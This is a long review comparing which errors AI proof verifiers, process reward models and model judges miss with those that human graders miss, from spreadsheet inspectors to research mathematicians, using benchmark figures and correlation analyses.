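The same benchmark suite includes ProverBench, in which models write proofs for 245 problems and an automatic verifier trained on expert labels grades them. By the verifier's grading, GPT-5.5-xhigh failed on 94 problems, only one because of a computational error and one because of an incomplete argument. Yet when the same model judged proofs, it accepted 15 with computational errors and 14 with incomplete arguments.

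A model that writes a proof has to do each calculation, but a model that checks one can read a calculation without redoing it, as the small judge that Zhou and colleagues studied did in the bandage problem. This explanation is a guess for GPT-5.5, because Kong and colleagues didn't look for a mechanism in that model.

The comparison is also less exact than it seems. The judge read several hundred flawed proofs chosen because they were hard to classify, and it may have caught most of their computational errors. The automatic verifier could also have missed some errors in GPT-5.5's own proofs. The figures do show that a model that rarely makes a kind of error can still miss it in someone else's work.

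Better provers nevertheless tended to be better at rejecting bad proofs. Kong and colleagues ranked 11 model settings on 31 doctoral-level problems that both tests share, once by proving score and once by a score on invalid proofs that took the models' reasons into account. The rank correlation was 0.784, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

But the better provers also tended to accept fewer valid proofs (rank correlation −0.492), so some of their success came from being strict. GPT-5.5-xhigh, the best prover, accepted only about 53% of the valid proofs in this subset. Across the 11 settings, proving ability correlated at 0.214 with the balanced score, which combines results on valid and invalid proofs.

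Eleven settings is a small sample, and two of them are the same model at different levels of effort. The proving scores also depend on the version of the test. GPT-5.5-xhigh scores 66.1 on the doctoral-level problems in an earlier abstract of *AdvancedMathBench* and 48.9 in the later version, which has fewer problems.

A weak prover can also learn to check well. Kong and colleagues trained Intern as a verifier and tested it on 94 proofs that they had kept out of the training data:

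| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the right verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the right reasons too | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More difficult, expert-labelled proofs added | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired, correct proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the model stricter, so it rejected more valid and invalid proofs alike. Rewarding the reasons helped it reject more invalid proofs without rejecting more valid ones. By the last stage, it accepted more valid proofs and rejected more invalid ones than the untrained model, so training had improved its judgment as well as its strictness.

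It then had a balanced score of 79.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5-xhigh on the same proofs, before Kong and colleagues required eight separate passes to accept a proof. Its training data may have included other proofs of the same problems, which would have given it an advantage. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a verifier's ability to prove things determines which errors it misses.

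### Olympiad solutions and research papers

Hard2Verify contains 1,860 steps from 200 solutions, and human annotators marked 780 of them as wrong, including any that relied on an earlier error. GPT-5 caught 78.7% of the wrong steps while accepting 94.4% of the correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 43.7%, and Llama-3.3-70B caught 10.1%.

Pandit and colleagues looked closely at solutions that ByteDance's open model Seed-OSS-36B had judged, though they didn't classify the errors. They found that the model repeatedly accepted claims with too little support. In one solution, it accepted a step where Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. In another, it accepted a step where Claude Sonnet 4 split the problem into cases and handled only one.

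These two examples are a leap and an incomplete argument, so they fit the pattern in VerifierBench. But two chosen examples can't show how common such errors are. According to the annotation guidelines, an overlooked case can also leave human annotators, like PRMs, with no particular step to mark as wrong.

The verifiers did better when they reasoned for longer. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its F1 on individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely helped, possibly because quick checks tend to miss the same gaps. A majority vote can't catch an error that most of the checks miss.

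In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers on errors in research mathematics. Their benchmark, ArxivMathGradingBench, consists of 100 papers posted to arXiv between 2023 and 2025, whose authors later disclosed a total of 109 errors. The verifier reads each paper and lists the locations of suspected errors.

GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, missed roughly 40% of the disclosed errors even after the researchers combined the findings of eight runs. This figure may understate the miss rate, because the model got credit for naming the right lemma whatever its objection was. It also reported many other errors, which are harder to assess because some may be real mistakes that the authors never disclosed.

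The disclosed errors include both gaps and slips. One author had overlooked an equation defining an object and no longer knew whether the main result was true. Another corrected a calculation mistake in a lemma, which left the main results unchanged. The authors had missed these errors before the first version appeared, so the errors may be harder to find than a typical mistake in a draft.

A second, smaller test used AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project that gives AI systems problems from mathematicians' own research. Referees had identified 24 errors in 13 of the 16 proofs. Here the verifier had to explain each error as well as locate it. GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort found 54% of the errors in one ordinary pass.

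When Barkallah and colleagues had the model rewrite the proof as separate modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then check the modules one at a time, it found 66% of the errors. Repeated checks raised this to 71%. The test had 24 errors, so the difference between 54% and 71% is only about four errors.

One of their olympiad examples shows why the rewriting might help. A proof establishes that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma treats this as if it meant that all nonzero members of S have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement and not the second. The mistake is much easier to see when a short module puts the two claims side by side than in a long proof, where the later claim sounds like a fair summary of the earlier one.

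### Where an error begins and where it shows

A verifier may flag an error in a proof only when the consequences of an earlier mistake appear, as the PRM did in the differential-equation example from SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, try to trace the visible error back to its source. Their method, PRO, checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether it properly supports the next one. If a step passes only the first check, PRO breaks that part of the solution into smaller pieces and checks again.

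PRO then lists at most five steps where the error might have started. It rewrites each one and checks whether the inconsistency goes away. Finally, it picks the likely source by comparing the candidates, using these results, the order of the steps and where the problem first appeared.

The researchers compared PRO with GoV, a method that checks each part of a solution only against what precedes it. In one test, Llama-3.3-70B used both methods to check arithmetic problems of adjustable depth, with errors planted in half of them. On the smallest problems, GoV scored 99.4% and PRO 98.4%. On the largest, GoV scored 46.6% and PRO 56.5%. This pattern would be consistent with errors spreading further in longer chains before they show.

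The results on other tasks are less clear. With Qwen2.5-72B on grade-school problems from ProcessBench, PRO found 76.8% of the first errors and GoV found 71.0%, but PRO accepted 90.7% of the correct solutions and GoV accepted 97.4%. On medical reasoning, PRO again found more errors than GoV and accepted fewer correct solutions. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the strongest model in the comparison, PRO and a single reading of the whole solution each found 80.7% of the first errors on the grade-school problems. Strong models may already use later steps to locate earlier mistakes when the solution is short.

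Wang and colleagues didn't measure the distance between the source and the symptom, and they tested no long proofs. GPT-5's difficulty in naming the first wrong step in Hard2Verify could come partly from this kind of late detection. It could also come from objecting to a sound step before the first wrong one, and Pandit and colleagues' totals don't separate the two.

### Whether gaps have replaced slips

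Among the proofs that strong judges wrongly accept, gaps (leaps and incomplete arguments) are now far more common than computational errors. Gaps account for 65 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 112 false acceptances, and computational errors account for 15. The share of gaps is 58% for both GPT-5.5 and Intern.

The most likely reason is that models now make many more unsupported leaps than computational errors. Leaps outnumber computational errors by 41 to 11 in Intern's failed proofs on ProverBench, and by 13 to 1 in GPT-5.5's failed proofs. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) likewise reports that unsupported inference was the most frequent error when models wrote proofs about path-planning algorithms without being given outside knowledge.

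Among the proofs GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted, the ratio of leaps to computational errors was 51 to 15, or about three and a half to one. If the flawed proofs in VerifierBench contained the two types in the same proportion as Intern's failures, GPT-5.5 missed both types at about the same rate. If the proportion was closer to that in GPT-5.5's own failures, it missed computational errors more often than leaps. The true proportion is uncertain because several models wrote the VerifierBench proofs. The automatic verifier used for the ProverBench figures may also have overlooked leaps.

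Judges seem good at spotting a proof that aims at the wrong conclusion, for example by trying to refute a true statement. Such proofs account for 27 of GPT-5.5's 94 failures as a prover but only one of the two judges' 363 false acceptances. However, Kong and colleagues discarded proofs that were easy to judge, which may have removed many proofs with this error.

So slips like the miscount in the ball problem now make up a smaller share of the errors that strong models miss, but there is no good evidence that these models catch slips more easily than gaps. GPT-5.5 is also no longer the newest model. Theron tested the newer Claude Opus 5.5 but didn't sort the errors by type, so that test doesn't settle the question.

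## Which errors human graders miss

People miss errors too, and how many they miss depends partly on whose work they are checking. People checking their own calculations may repeat the thinking that led to a mistake, while those checking a stranger's work start fresh but may not know what the author intended. Journal referees also have to decide how much detail an author may leave out. The most detailed figures by type of error come from studies of students solving statistics problems and people inspecting spreadsheets. Studies of mathematicians are closer to proof checking, but the experts in them sometimes disagree about whether a gap is an error.

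### The people who labelled PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human judgments on the steps of 75,000 solutions. The labellers had a large advantage over the PRM because they usually knew there was an error to find. They saw the correct final answer to each problem, and in the phase that produced about 95% of the labels, the researchers mostly sent them solutions with wrong final answers.

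A labeller given GPT-4's solution to the ball problem would see that it ends in 1/6 and that the correct answer is 1/3. The labeller would then know that some step was wrong, might guess that the solution had lost a factor of two, and would know to look again if the first reading turned up no mistake. The PRM isn't given the correct answer and doesn't check the solution a second time.

The labellers didn't see a worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one method. They did get the answer, since it could help them clear up their own misunderstandings.

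Labellers don't have this help when wrong reasoning leads to the right answer, as when a wrong period still gave the correct 65th letter in the repeating sequence. They saw few such solutions because the researchers selected for wrong answers. PRM800K therefore contains little evidence about whether people notice errors in solutions with correct answers.

The admission test gives a rough idea of how accurate the labellers were. On 30 test questions, candidates had to agree at least 75% of the time with researchers who had marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong. The researchers later mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each of ten rounds of labelling and removed people whose performance dropped too far. The 75% was a minimum, so the average labeller was probably better. A labeller could also disagree with the researchers by rejecting a sound step, so the other 25% isn't a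 miss rate.

Two of the labelling rules make human misses even harder to count. Labellers stopped checking a solution at the first step they marked negative, so if one wrongly rejected step 3, there is no record of whether they would have caught the real error in step 7. They also had to mark a step negative if it contained a calculation that was hard to verify, even if the result was right. They therefore didn't have to choose, as most human checkers do, between redoing a long calculation and trusting it.

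### Checking one's own work

Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, watched people solve two statistics problems. Ten participants thought aloud as they worked, and ten were told to check each part of the solution after finishing it. The participants made 56 errors and noticed 25 of them.

About half of the errors they noticed were computational, but that may only mean that computational errors were the most common kind.

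The participants most often noticed an error because a calculation gave an extreme value. This works well for a misplaced decimal point but not for an error that produces a believable number, such as a probability of 1/6 where the answer is 1/3. The checking instructions led people to remove only nine errors. People tended to follow the instructions without much thought, although some found errors by repeating the solution, which nobody did without being told to check.

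*Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) summarises a later study by Allwood that does give detection rates by type. Students made 327 errors while solving mathematical problems. About 60% were execution errors, such as miscalculations, and the students caught 83% of these as they worked. They caught 48% of their errors in choosing a solution method, 25% of the higher-level mathematical errors, and none of the steps they had skipped.

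Skipped steps made up only 9% of the errors, or about 30, compared with nearly 200 execution errors. But the students fixed most of their execution errors and none of their skipped steps, so each kind made up 29% of the errors that remained. A person who looked only at the finished solutions would think the students skipped steps about as often as they made execution errors.

This is the clearest human evidence that omissions are hard to detect. When a student adds two numbers wrongly, the wrong sum is on the page and may look odd later, but a forgotten step leaves nothing to look at, and the student has presumably also forgotten that it was needed. However, Allwood measured what students noticed spontaneously while solving the problem, so a deliberate check afterwards might have turned up some of the missing steps.

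In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) asked people to make a deliberate check. He had 72 business students build spreadsheets to price a garden-sized wall. The task needed only simple arithmetic, but 27 of the spreadsheets contained an error. Of the 30 errors, 17 were omissions and 13 were errors of logic. Panko counted no mechanical errors, such as typing slips, but allowed that some of the logic errors may have been slips.

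In eleven of the omissions, the student forgot that each crew had two workers. In Panko's model answer, the labour comes to 48 hours and the bid for a brick wall to $1,373. With only one worker per crew, these fall to 24 hours and about $998. That price is believable, and each formula in the spreadsheet may be correct for the numbers it uses, so the student has to reread the description of the job to find the mistake.

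Nineteen students with faulty spreadsheets then had 20 minutes of instruction in finding errors and checked their own work without knowing whether it contained errors. Only three found and fixed their errors. In two earlier experiments, accountants and business students caught about half of the errors that researchers had planted in a spreadsheet. Panko suspected that the mindset that leads someone to make an error also keeps them from seeing it. He also thought that the students' spreadsheets might be harder to read than the researchers', so checking their own work may not explain the whole difference.

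The wording of the task probably contributed to the number of omissions. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, called the high omission rate in this task an anomaly, because the description packed the crew size, days and hours into two short sentences and overloaded people's memory. The wording affects how often people make omissions but not how well they detect them.

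### Inspecting someone else's work

Most cells in a spreadsheet depend on earlier ones, as steps in a solution do, so a single error can spoil everything after it. Panko's 2016 review reports that, in nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people found 60% of the errors on average. In one of these experiments, described in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, they caught 63% and were overconfident about how well they had done.

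The students then inspected the spreadsheet again in groups of three, which raised the detection rate to 83%. No group found an error that all three members had missed alone, so the improvement came only from pooling what they had already found. One group left out an error that a member had caught.

If each student had missed 37% of the errors at random, all three members of a group would have missed the same error only about 5% of the time:

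0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05

By this calculation, the groups should have missed only 5% of the errors, but they missed 17%, presumably because some errors were hard for everyone. Adding checkers helps less when they all find the same errors difficult.

Panko reports that groups helped most with the types of error that were especially hard to detect. This is partly because a group can't do much better on errors that nearly every student catches alone. In his later paper on classifying spreadsheet errors, he adds that the students in this experiment caught omissions much less often than other errors.

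A similar pattern appears in proofreading. According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), people catch about 85% to 95% of misspellings that don't form a word, such as "ther" for "there". They catch only about 70% of those that form another word, such as "love" for "live", and far fewer grammatical errors. A reader can spot "ther" from the word alone but has to follow the sentence to notice that "love" is wrong.

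Detection rates are lower for software. *Thinking is Bad* puts them at 40% to 60% for a programmer inspecting code alone, while Panko's 2016 review gives 20% to 40%.

These experiments mostly used planted errors. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) tested natural ones, using spreadsheets that students had built for an earlier study. Other students inspected one spreadsheet each and found 54 of the 97 natural errors, or 56%. That is close to the 60% average, so planted errors don't seem to have been much easier for people to catch.

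The inspectors found 11 of the 16 execution errors (69%), where the author had the right plan but entered it wrongly. They found 39 of the 81 planning mistakes (48%), where the author had the wrong formula in mind. Aurigemma and Panko suggest that planning mistakes leave less of a trace on the spreadsheet. The gap resembles the one in Allwood's study, but with only 16 execution errors it could easily be due to chance.

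Not every study finds that omissions are hard to detect. Aurigemma and Panko also describe an experiment by Warren Anderson (2004), in which 65 people who averaged nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience looked for 15 planted errors. They caught 37% of the errors overall, and the table shows some of the detection rates by error type.

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Formula omits a variable | 58% |
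| Operations in the wrong order | 57% |
| "25" typed instead of the cell name "C25" | 55% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% |
| Number stored as text | 15% |
| Date that fails after the year 1999 | 2% |

People caught the omitted variable more often than any other error, perhaps because a formula with a missing term can look wrong beside its neighbours, whereas nothing in the wall spreadsheet showed that a worker was missing. People also overlooked two-thirds of the typing errors in the data, even though these are among the simplest errors. A wrong number that looks plausible gives a reader no reason to compare it with the original.

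Finding the hardest errors in Anderson's table required specialised knowledge of how spreadsheets handle text and dates. It's uncertain whether general experience helps much. Panko's 2016 review cites one study in which experienced users inspected spreadsheets faster than others but found no more errors. His 2008 paper cites another in which professional developers were better than students at finding faulty formulas and violations of the task's rules.

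### What mathematicians overlook and what they dispute

Experience helps people judge short proofs. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock asked 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students to judge six short proofs, three of which contained clear mistakes. Every mathematician rejected all three flawed proofs. The students accepted them in 28 of 54 verdicts, which is no better than chance.

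One flawed proof relies on the claim that any number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves a remainder of 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, since its only prime factor is 3. The claim sounds reasonable in the middle of a proof, and eight of the 18 students accepted the argument. To reject it, a reader has to test a claim stated as a known fact.

The students and mathematicians took about equally long, but eye tracking showed that they read differently. The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were trying to work out the unstated reasons that connect one line to the next.

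The mathematicians disagreed about the other three proofs. They accepted one by 7 votes to 5, rejected another by 7 to 5, and split evenly on the third. The rejected proof is meant to show that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is too. It goes directly from n² = n × n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n.

The conclusion is true because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide at least one of its factors. But the proof doesn't mention this fact, and the same argument fails if 4 replaces 3, since 4 divides 2 × 2 but doesn't divide 2. The proof is valid only if its author may take the fact about primes for granted.

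In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) gave eight mathematicians the same proof and had them think aloud. All eight noticed a gap in it and knew how to fill it. Five eventually rejected the proof, each with some reservations. They had trouble deciding because they knew only that the proof's author was a student on an introductory course, but not which theorems the course had covered.

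The education researchers who introduced this proof into the literature judged it invalid. If their judgment is taken as correct, anyone who accepts the proof is counted as missing an error, even a mathematician who saw the gap and considered it harmless. A human miss rate on proofs can therefore include many disagreements about standards, especially if every unproved step counts as an error.

One way to tell whether graders overlooked an error or disagree that it is one is to show them the objection and see whether they change their minds. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) did this in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, with 109 mathematicians and a proof from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about the proof, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most of those who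 had accepted it still did after reading a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it.

If the mathematicians who accepted the proof had overlooked the problem, more of them should have changed their minds. Some may have been reluctant to reverse a verdict they had just given, but the divide between pure and applied mathematicians also suggests that standards differ. Those who rejected the proof were more confident than those who accepted it, so some of the acceptances were probably close decisions.

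Such disagreement may be limited to unusual or borderline arguments. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they strongly agreed that the typical proofs were valid. However, experts can also disagree about a proof that uses ordinary methods, such as the one about divisibility by 3, when it omits a justification and they don't know what the author may assume.

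Mathematicians take shortcuts that could cause them to miss errors. The participants in Weber's study read 225 assertions they could have checked and accepted 122 of them at once without comment. They rejected 20, couldn't decide about six, and accepted the remaining 77 after some thought. In 19 of those 77 cases, they relied only on examples.

One assertion was that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8, for every even a. A mathematician tried a = 2, got 10, and moved on. The assertion is true, but the same test would have supported the false claim that 3ᵃ + 1 always leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 16, which fails for a = 4 because 82 leaves a remainder of 2. Another mathematician tested an assertion with the number 8, although the proof had already ruled out even numbers.

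These shortcuts seem to have done little harm in the experiment, since the mathematicians who reached a verdict agreed on six of the eight arguments. They also chose their examples deliberately. The one looking for a counterexample to a claim about powers of 2, for instance, first tried powers of 2 and then even numbers that weren't powers of 2. But the arguments were short, and a proof many pages long contains far more assertions for a reader to accept without checking.

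### Errors that survive refereeing

Referees let some errors pass on purpose, so a published error isn't necessarily one they missed. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes how paid experts graded AI-written answers to research problems in 2026. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, which is roughly what journals mean when they accept a paper "with minor revisions". The article calls this threshold somewhat murky, and some answers were borderline. The graders also had only two days of meetings for a process that typically takes half a year or more.

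Formalizing a proof, which means rewriting it in a language that a computer program can check, can expose errors that referees overlooked as well as those they tolerated. The program accepts no step without a complete justification.

Formalizing a published proof shows which errors remained in print but not which ones referees caught before publication, so it can't give a miss rate for referees, either overall or by type of error. If it turned up few serious errors, that could mean that referees are good at catching them or that mathematicians who used the theorem had already found and repaired the worst ones, and formalization alone can't settle which.

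Later readers may also catch fewer errors than one would expect. In a study of how mathematicians check papers for journals, Greiffenhagen distinguishes how referees read from how researchers read for their own work. Researchers often look for passages that might help with their own problems instead of reading a paper from start to finish. A lemma that nobody needs may therefore get little checking after the referee has approved it, even in a paper with many readers.

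## Whether verifiers and human graders miss the same errors

People and step verifiers both tend to miss skipped steps and wrong numbers that look believable, but they may not miss the same ones. If a person and a verifier each miss 30 of 100 errors, the number that both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 30.

Verifiers may miss the same errors as people because many PRMs learn from steps that people labelled. When the labellers accept a wrong step, the PRM learns to accept steps like it. Some errors may also be plausible enough to fool any reader. The false claim about prime factors that eight of 18 students accepted, for example, gives no outward sign that it is wrong.

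Training may make a model's wrong answers more convincing. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had three lightweight commercial models judge answers to grade-school problems from a small model, Tulu3.1-8B, at different stages of its training. Some wrong answers passed when the judges saw only the answer. When the judges could also read the reasoning, they rejected 71.7% of these answers if the model had learned only from worked examples, but 60.2% after a further stage that trained it towards preferred responses. More fluent reasoning may mislead people too, but this comparison used only model judges.

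The opposing view is that people and models miss different errors because they check differently. People tend to notice extreme values and test a claim on one or two examples, while a model may check that two numbers match without working out either. People and models also excuse different faults. In QEDBench, experts deducted marks for missing assumptions, which model judges often let pass.

Researchers can test whether verifiers and human graders miss the same errors by comparing how often each misses a given type of error, or by comparing which individual errors each misses. The results can differ. Suppose a person and a verifier each overlook 40 out of 100 missing conditions. That type of error is equally hard for both, but they would share only about 16 misses if their misses were unrelated, and 40 if they overlooked exactly the same ones.

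### Whether the same types are hard for both

Song and colleagues had human volunteers complete part of PRMBench, which allows a rough comparison with verifiers by error type. The table leaves out the category of only correct solutions. The numbers in brackets rank the types within each group, with 1 for the lowest score.

| Planted error | People | Average PRM | Average proprietary judge |
|---|---|---|---|
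| Redundant step | 80.2 (1) | 50.5 (1) | 64.6 (3) |
| Wrong-domain rule | 81.3 (2) | 56.3 (4) | 70.4 (6) |
| Missing condition | 81.6 (3) | 54.4 (3) | 61.6 (1) |
| Circular reasoning | 81.7 (4) | 52.9 (2) | 62.0 (2) |
| Deceptive step | 82.1 (5) | 59.5 (6) | 65.6 (4) |
| False statement | 84.8 (6) | 61.5 (7) | 72.4 (8) |
| Contradiction between steps | 85.0 (7) | 58.1 (5) | 68.6 (5) |
| Confident false statement | 86.1 (8) | 64.2 (8) | 70.7 (7) |

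Spearman's formula gives the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a type's two ranks and n is the number of types. For people and PRMs, the ranks differ by 2 on three types and by 1 on two others, so the squares add up to 14:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 14) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.83

For people and judges, the squares add up to 38, mostly because wrong-domain rules rank second for people and sixth for judges:

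ρ = 1 − (6 × 38) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.55

These figures suggest that the types of error people find hard are also hard for PRMs and, less consistently, for judges. That would fit the inheritance view, since PRMs, unlike judges, learn directly from step labels.

The human data are too limited to support much of this. Song and colleagues recruited three volunteers, each with a bachelor's degree or equivalent, and picked 50 cases from each category. Each volunteer handled all the sampled cases in three categories, so differences between categories may only reflect who graded them.

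The human scores also span only six points, and four of them lie within one point of each other. With 50 cases per category, each score depends on roughly 80 to 140 wrong steps, so chance could easily reorder those four. Swapping the scores for wrong-domain rules and circular reasoning, which differ by 0.4 points, would raise the correlation to 0.93 for PRMs and 0.74 for judges.

The gap between PRMs and judges disappears for one pair of models. The strongest PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, and GPT-4o used as a judge both have a rank correlation of 0.64 with the human scores.

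If PRMs inherit blind spots through human labels, PRMs trained on those labels should resemble people more than PRMs trained on automatic ones. Two PRMs in the comparison allow a crude check. Llemma-PRM800k-7B, trained on the human labels in PRM800K, has a rank correlation of 0.38 with the human scores. Math-Shepherd, trained on automatic Monte Carlo labels, has a correlation of 0.45. This result doesn't support the inheritance view, but it is weak evidence because both PRMs did little better on the benchmark than a verifier that approves everything.

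The three groups agree most clearly on which error types are hardest and easiest to catch. For all three, missing conditions are among the three hardest types, and confident false statements are among the two easiest. This is probably not entirely an accident of the human sample, given how often omissions caused trouble in the spreadsheet and problem-solving experiments.

People also scored at least 80 on every type, while the average model judge scored between 62 and 72. If these scores reflect how many errors each group caught, people must have caught many of the planted errors that the models missed, because the errors both groups missed can't outnumber the errors people missed.

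### What a test of individual errors would need

A study of joint misses would give the same flawed solutions to people and to a verifier and record both verdicts on every error. With invented numbers, the result for 100 errors might look like this:

| | Verifier catches it | Verifier misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Person catches it | 55 | 15 |
| Person misses it | 5 | 25 |

The person misses 30 of the 100 errors and the verifier misses 40. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 12 of the same errors, since 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. They actually have 25 misses in common, so the person misses 25 of the 40 errors that the verifier misses.

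The researchers would also have to locate the errors without relying on the people being tested, and make a separate table for each type of error. If some types are hard for both people and verifiers and others are easy for both, a single table will show many joint misses even if the person's and the verifier's misses are unrelated within each type.

A study of faked photographs comes close to this design. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars and spoiled food. They used six image generators to make 1,200 synthetic counterparts. Each of 136 people without special training judged 20 images, and four AI models judged all 1,400. The researchers knew which images were synthetic because they had made them.

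Tan and colleagues recorded whether each person and model was right about each image, then correlated these results. The models' results correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 with each other but only at 0.26 to 0.34 with people's. Most people and most models were wrong on 15.2% of the images. Most models but not most people were wrong on 18.8%, and most people but not most models were wrong on 10.4%.

This overlap is weaker than the inheritance view would suggest, but greater than chance. If ties count as correct, the models were wrong on 34.0% of the images and people on 25.6%. If those errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 8.7% of the images, but they were both wrong on nearly twice that share.

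The low correlation with people is partly a result of the study's design. Each image received only two or three human verdicts on average, so the human results were noisy, which lowers their correlation with anything. People also called 35.8% of the real photographs fake, a mistake the models never made because they rarely called any image fake.

In the same data, people detected between 48.5% and 93.0% of the fakes, depending on the generator, and the models detected between 5.9% and 97.6% on average. The six generators rank almost identically by human and model detection rates, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but human and model results on individual images correlated weakly. People and models can therefore have trouble with the same generators without failing on the same images.

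The answer also depends on how researchers define the types. When Tan and colleagues sorted the images by subject instead of by generator, people were least accurate on receipts and lists (60.8%), while Gemini 3 Flash was most accurate on them (90.0%). People often rejected real receipts because of creases and warping, which are normal in thermal paper. Sorting PRMBench's errors by what a checker must do to find them might likewise change the answer.

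### How far people and judges agree on mathematics

Zhu and colleagues had people and models judge the same mathematical answers, and used an answer key to determine which were correct. They chose 40 answers, half of them wrong, to competition problems of moderate difficulty. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a placement test each judged eight answers with the reasoning shown and eight without. The three commercial models judged all 40.

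The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With the reasoning shown, κ between students and models was 0.50. Unrelated mistakes would already give a κ of about 0.43, because two raters also agree when both are right. The students were right 80.9% of the time and the models 84.8%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on about 69% of answers and both wrong on about 3%, so they would agree on about 72%. κ corrects for chance agreement, which is about 50% when half the answers are wrong and raters reject about half.

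A κ of 0.50 corresponds to agreement on 75% of answers, which implies that the students and models were both wrong on nearly 5%. They shared somewhat more mistakes than chance would produce, but made most of their mistakes on different answers. This estimate is rough because it combines averages over students, models and answers. It also counts correct answers that both rejected. The researchers deliberately included many answers that the models misjudged without seeing the reasoning, so the overlap on an ordinary sample could differ.

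Showing the reasoning raised the models' accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%, while the students' accuracy fell slightly, from 83.6% to 80.9%. The students could evidently work out many of the answers themselves. When Zhu and colleagues let the models reason before judging an answer shown without reasoning, the models' accuracy reached 85.0% and their agreement with the students rose from almost zero to 0.48. Some of the apparent difference between people and models therefore came from how much the models reasoned before answering.

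### Judges that forgive what people penalise

Evidence from real students' work more strongly supports the view that people and models fail differently. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four language models graded 224 high-school exam answers using a reference solution with a marking scheme for each step. No model gave the same score as the expert more than 38% of the time. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, was off by at least two points on 26.3% of the answers.

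A second human grader marked 50 of the answers and matched the first expert on 82.0% of them. On the rest, their marks differed by less than two points. An ambiguous marking scheme therefore can't be the main reason the models disagreed with the expert.

Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert's by at least two points on 64 answers, which Mao and colleagues sorted by cause. In 26 cases, the model and the expert disagreed about how serious an error was, often because the model gave credit for work that followed from a miscalculation. In 20 cases, the expert penalised a logical gap, such as a missing condition, more heavily than the model did. In the other 18, unusual formatting or skipped steps led the model to misgrade the answer.

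The first two groups suggest that Gemini graded more leniently than the expert, and it may have detected the error in many of those cases. A careful count of joint misses would have to separate errors that a judge never mentions from those it mentions but does not penalize.

The models were better at grading solutions written by other models than students' answers to the same problems. Gemini matched the expert's score on 67.6% of the model-written solutions, compared with 37.7% of the students' answers. Mao and colleagues found that students' errors varied more than models' errors and that students' next steps were harder for a small language model to predict. Rewriting the text's surface style didn't close the gap. People and model judges may therefore disagree less on AI-written work, which is what step verifiers mostly check.

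Experts and model judges agree more closely on graduate-level proofs, though the evidence comes from an old judge, GPT-4o. For *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) had five models prove 11 results in graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. Three experienced graders of graduate mathematics marked every proof without knowing which model had written it, and GPT-4o judged the same proofs.

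Agreement between two experts averaged κ = 0.68, and agreement between an expert and the judge averaged 0.50. When the models were told to reason step by step in their proofs, the averages were 0.61 and 0.57, so the judge agreed with the experts almost as well as they agreed with each other. With 55 proofs in each condition, both gaps are fairly uncertain. Agreement between experts also varied widely on the step-by-step proofs, from 0.48 to 0.83 depending on the pair.

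Proof length seems to have affected GPT-4o, the judge, more than the experts. GPT-4o accepted four of the 11 ordinary proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (36%), while the experts accepted 21% on average. With step-by-step prompting, Flash-Lite's answers grew to an average of 7,611 words. GPT-4o then accepted none of them, while the experts still accepted 18%. If GPT-4o simply missed the same errors as the experts, one wouldn't expect it to be more lenient than they were on the shorter proofs and stricter on the longer ones.

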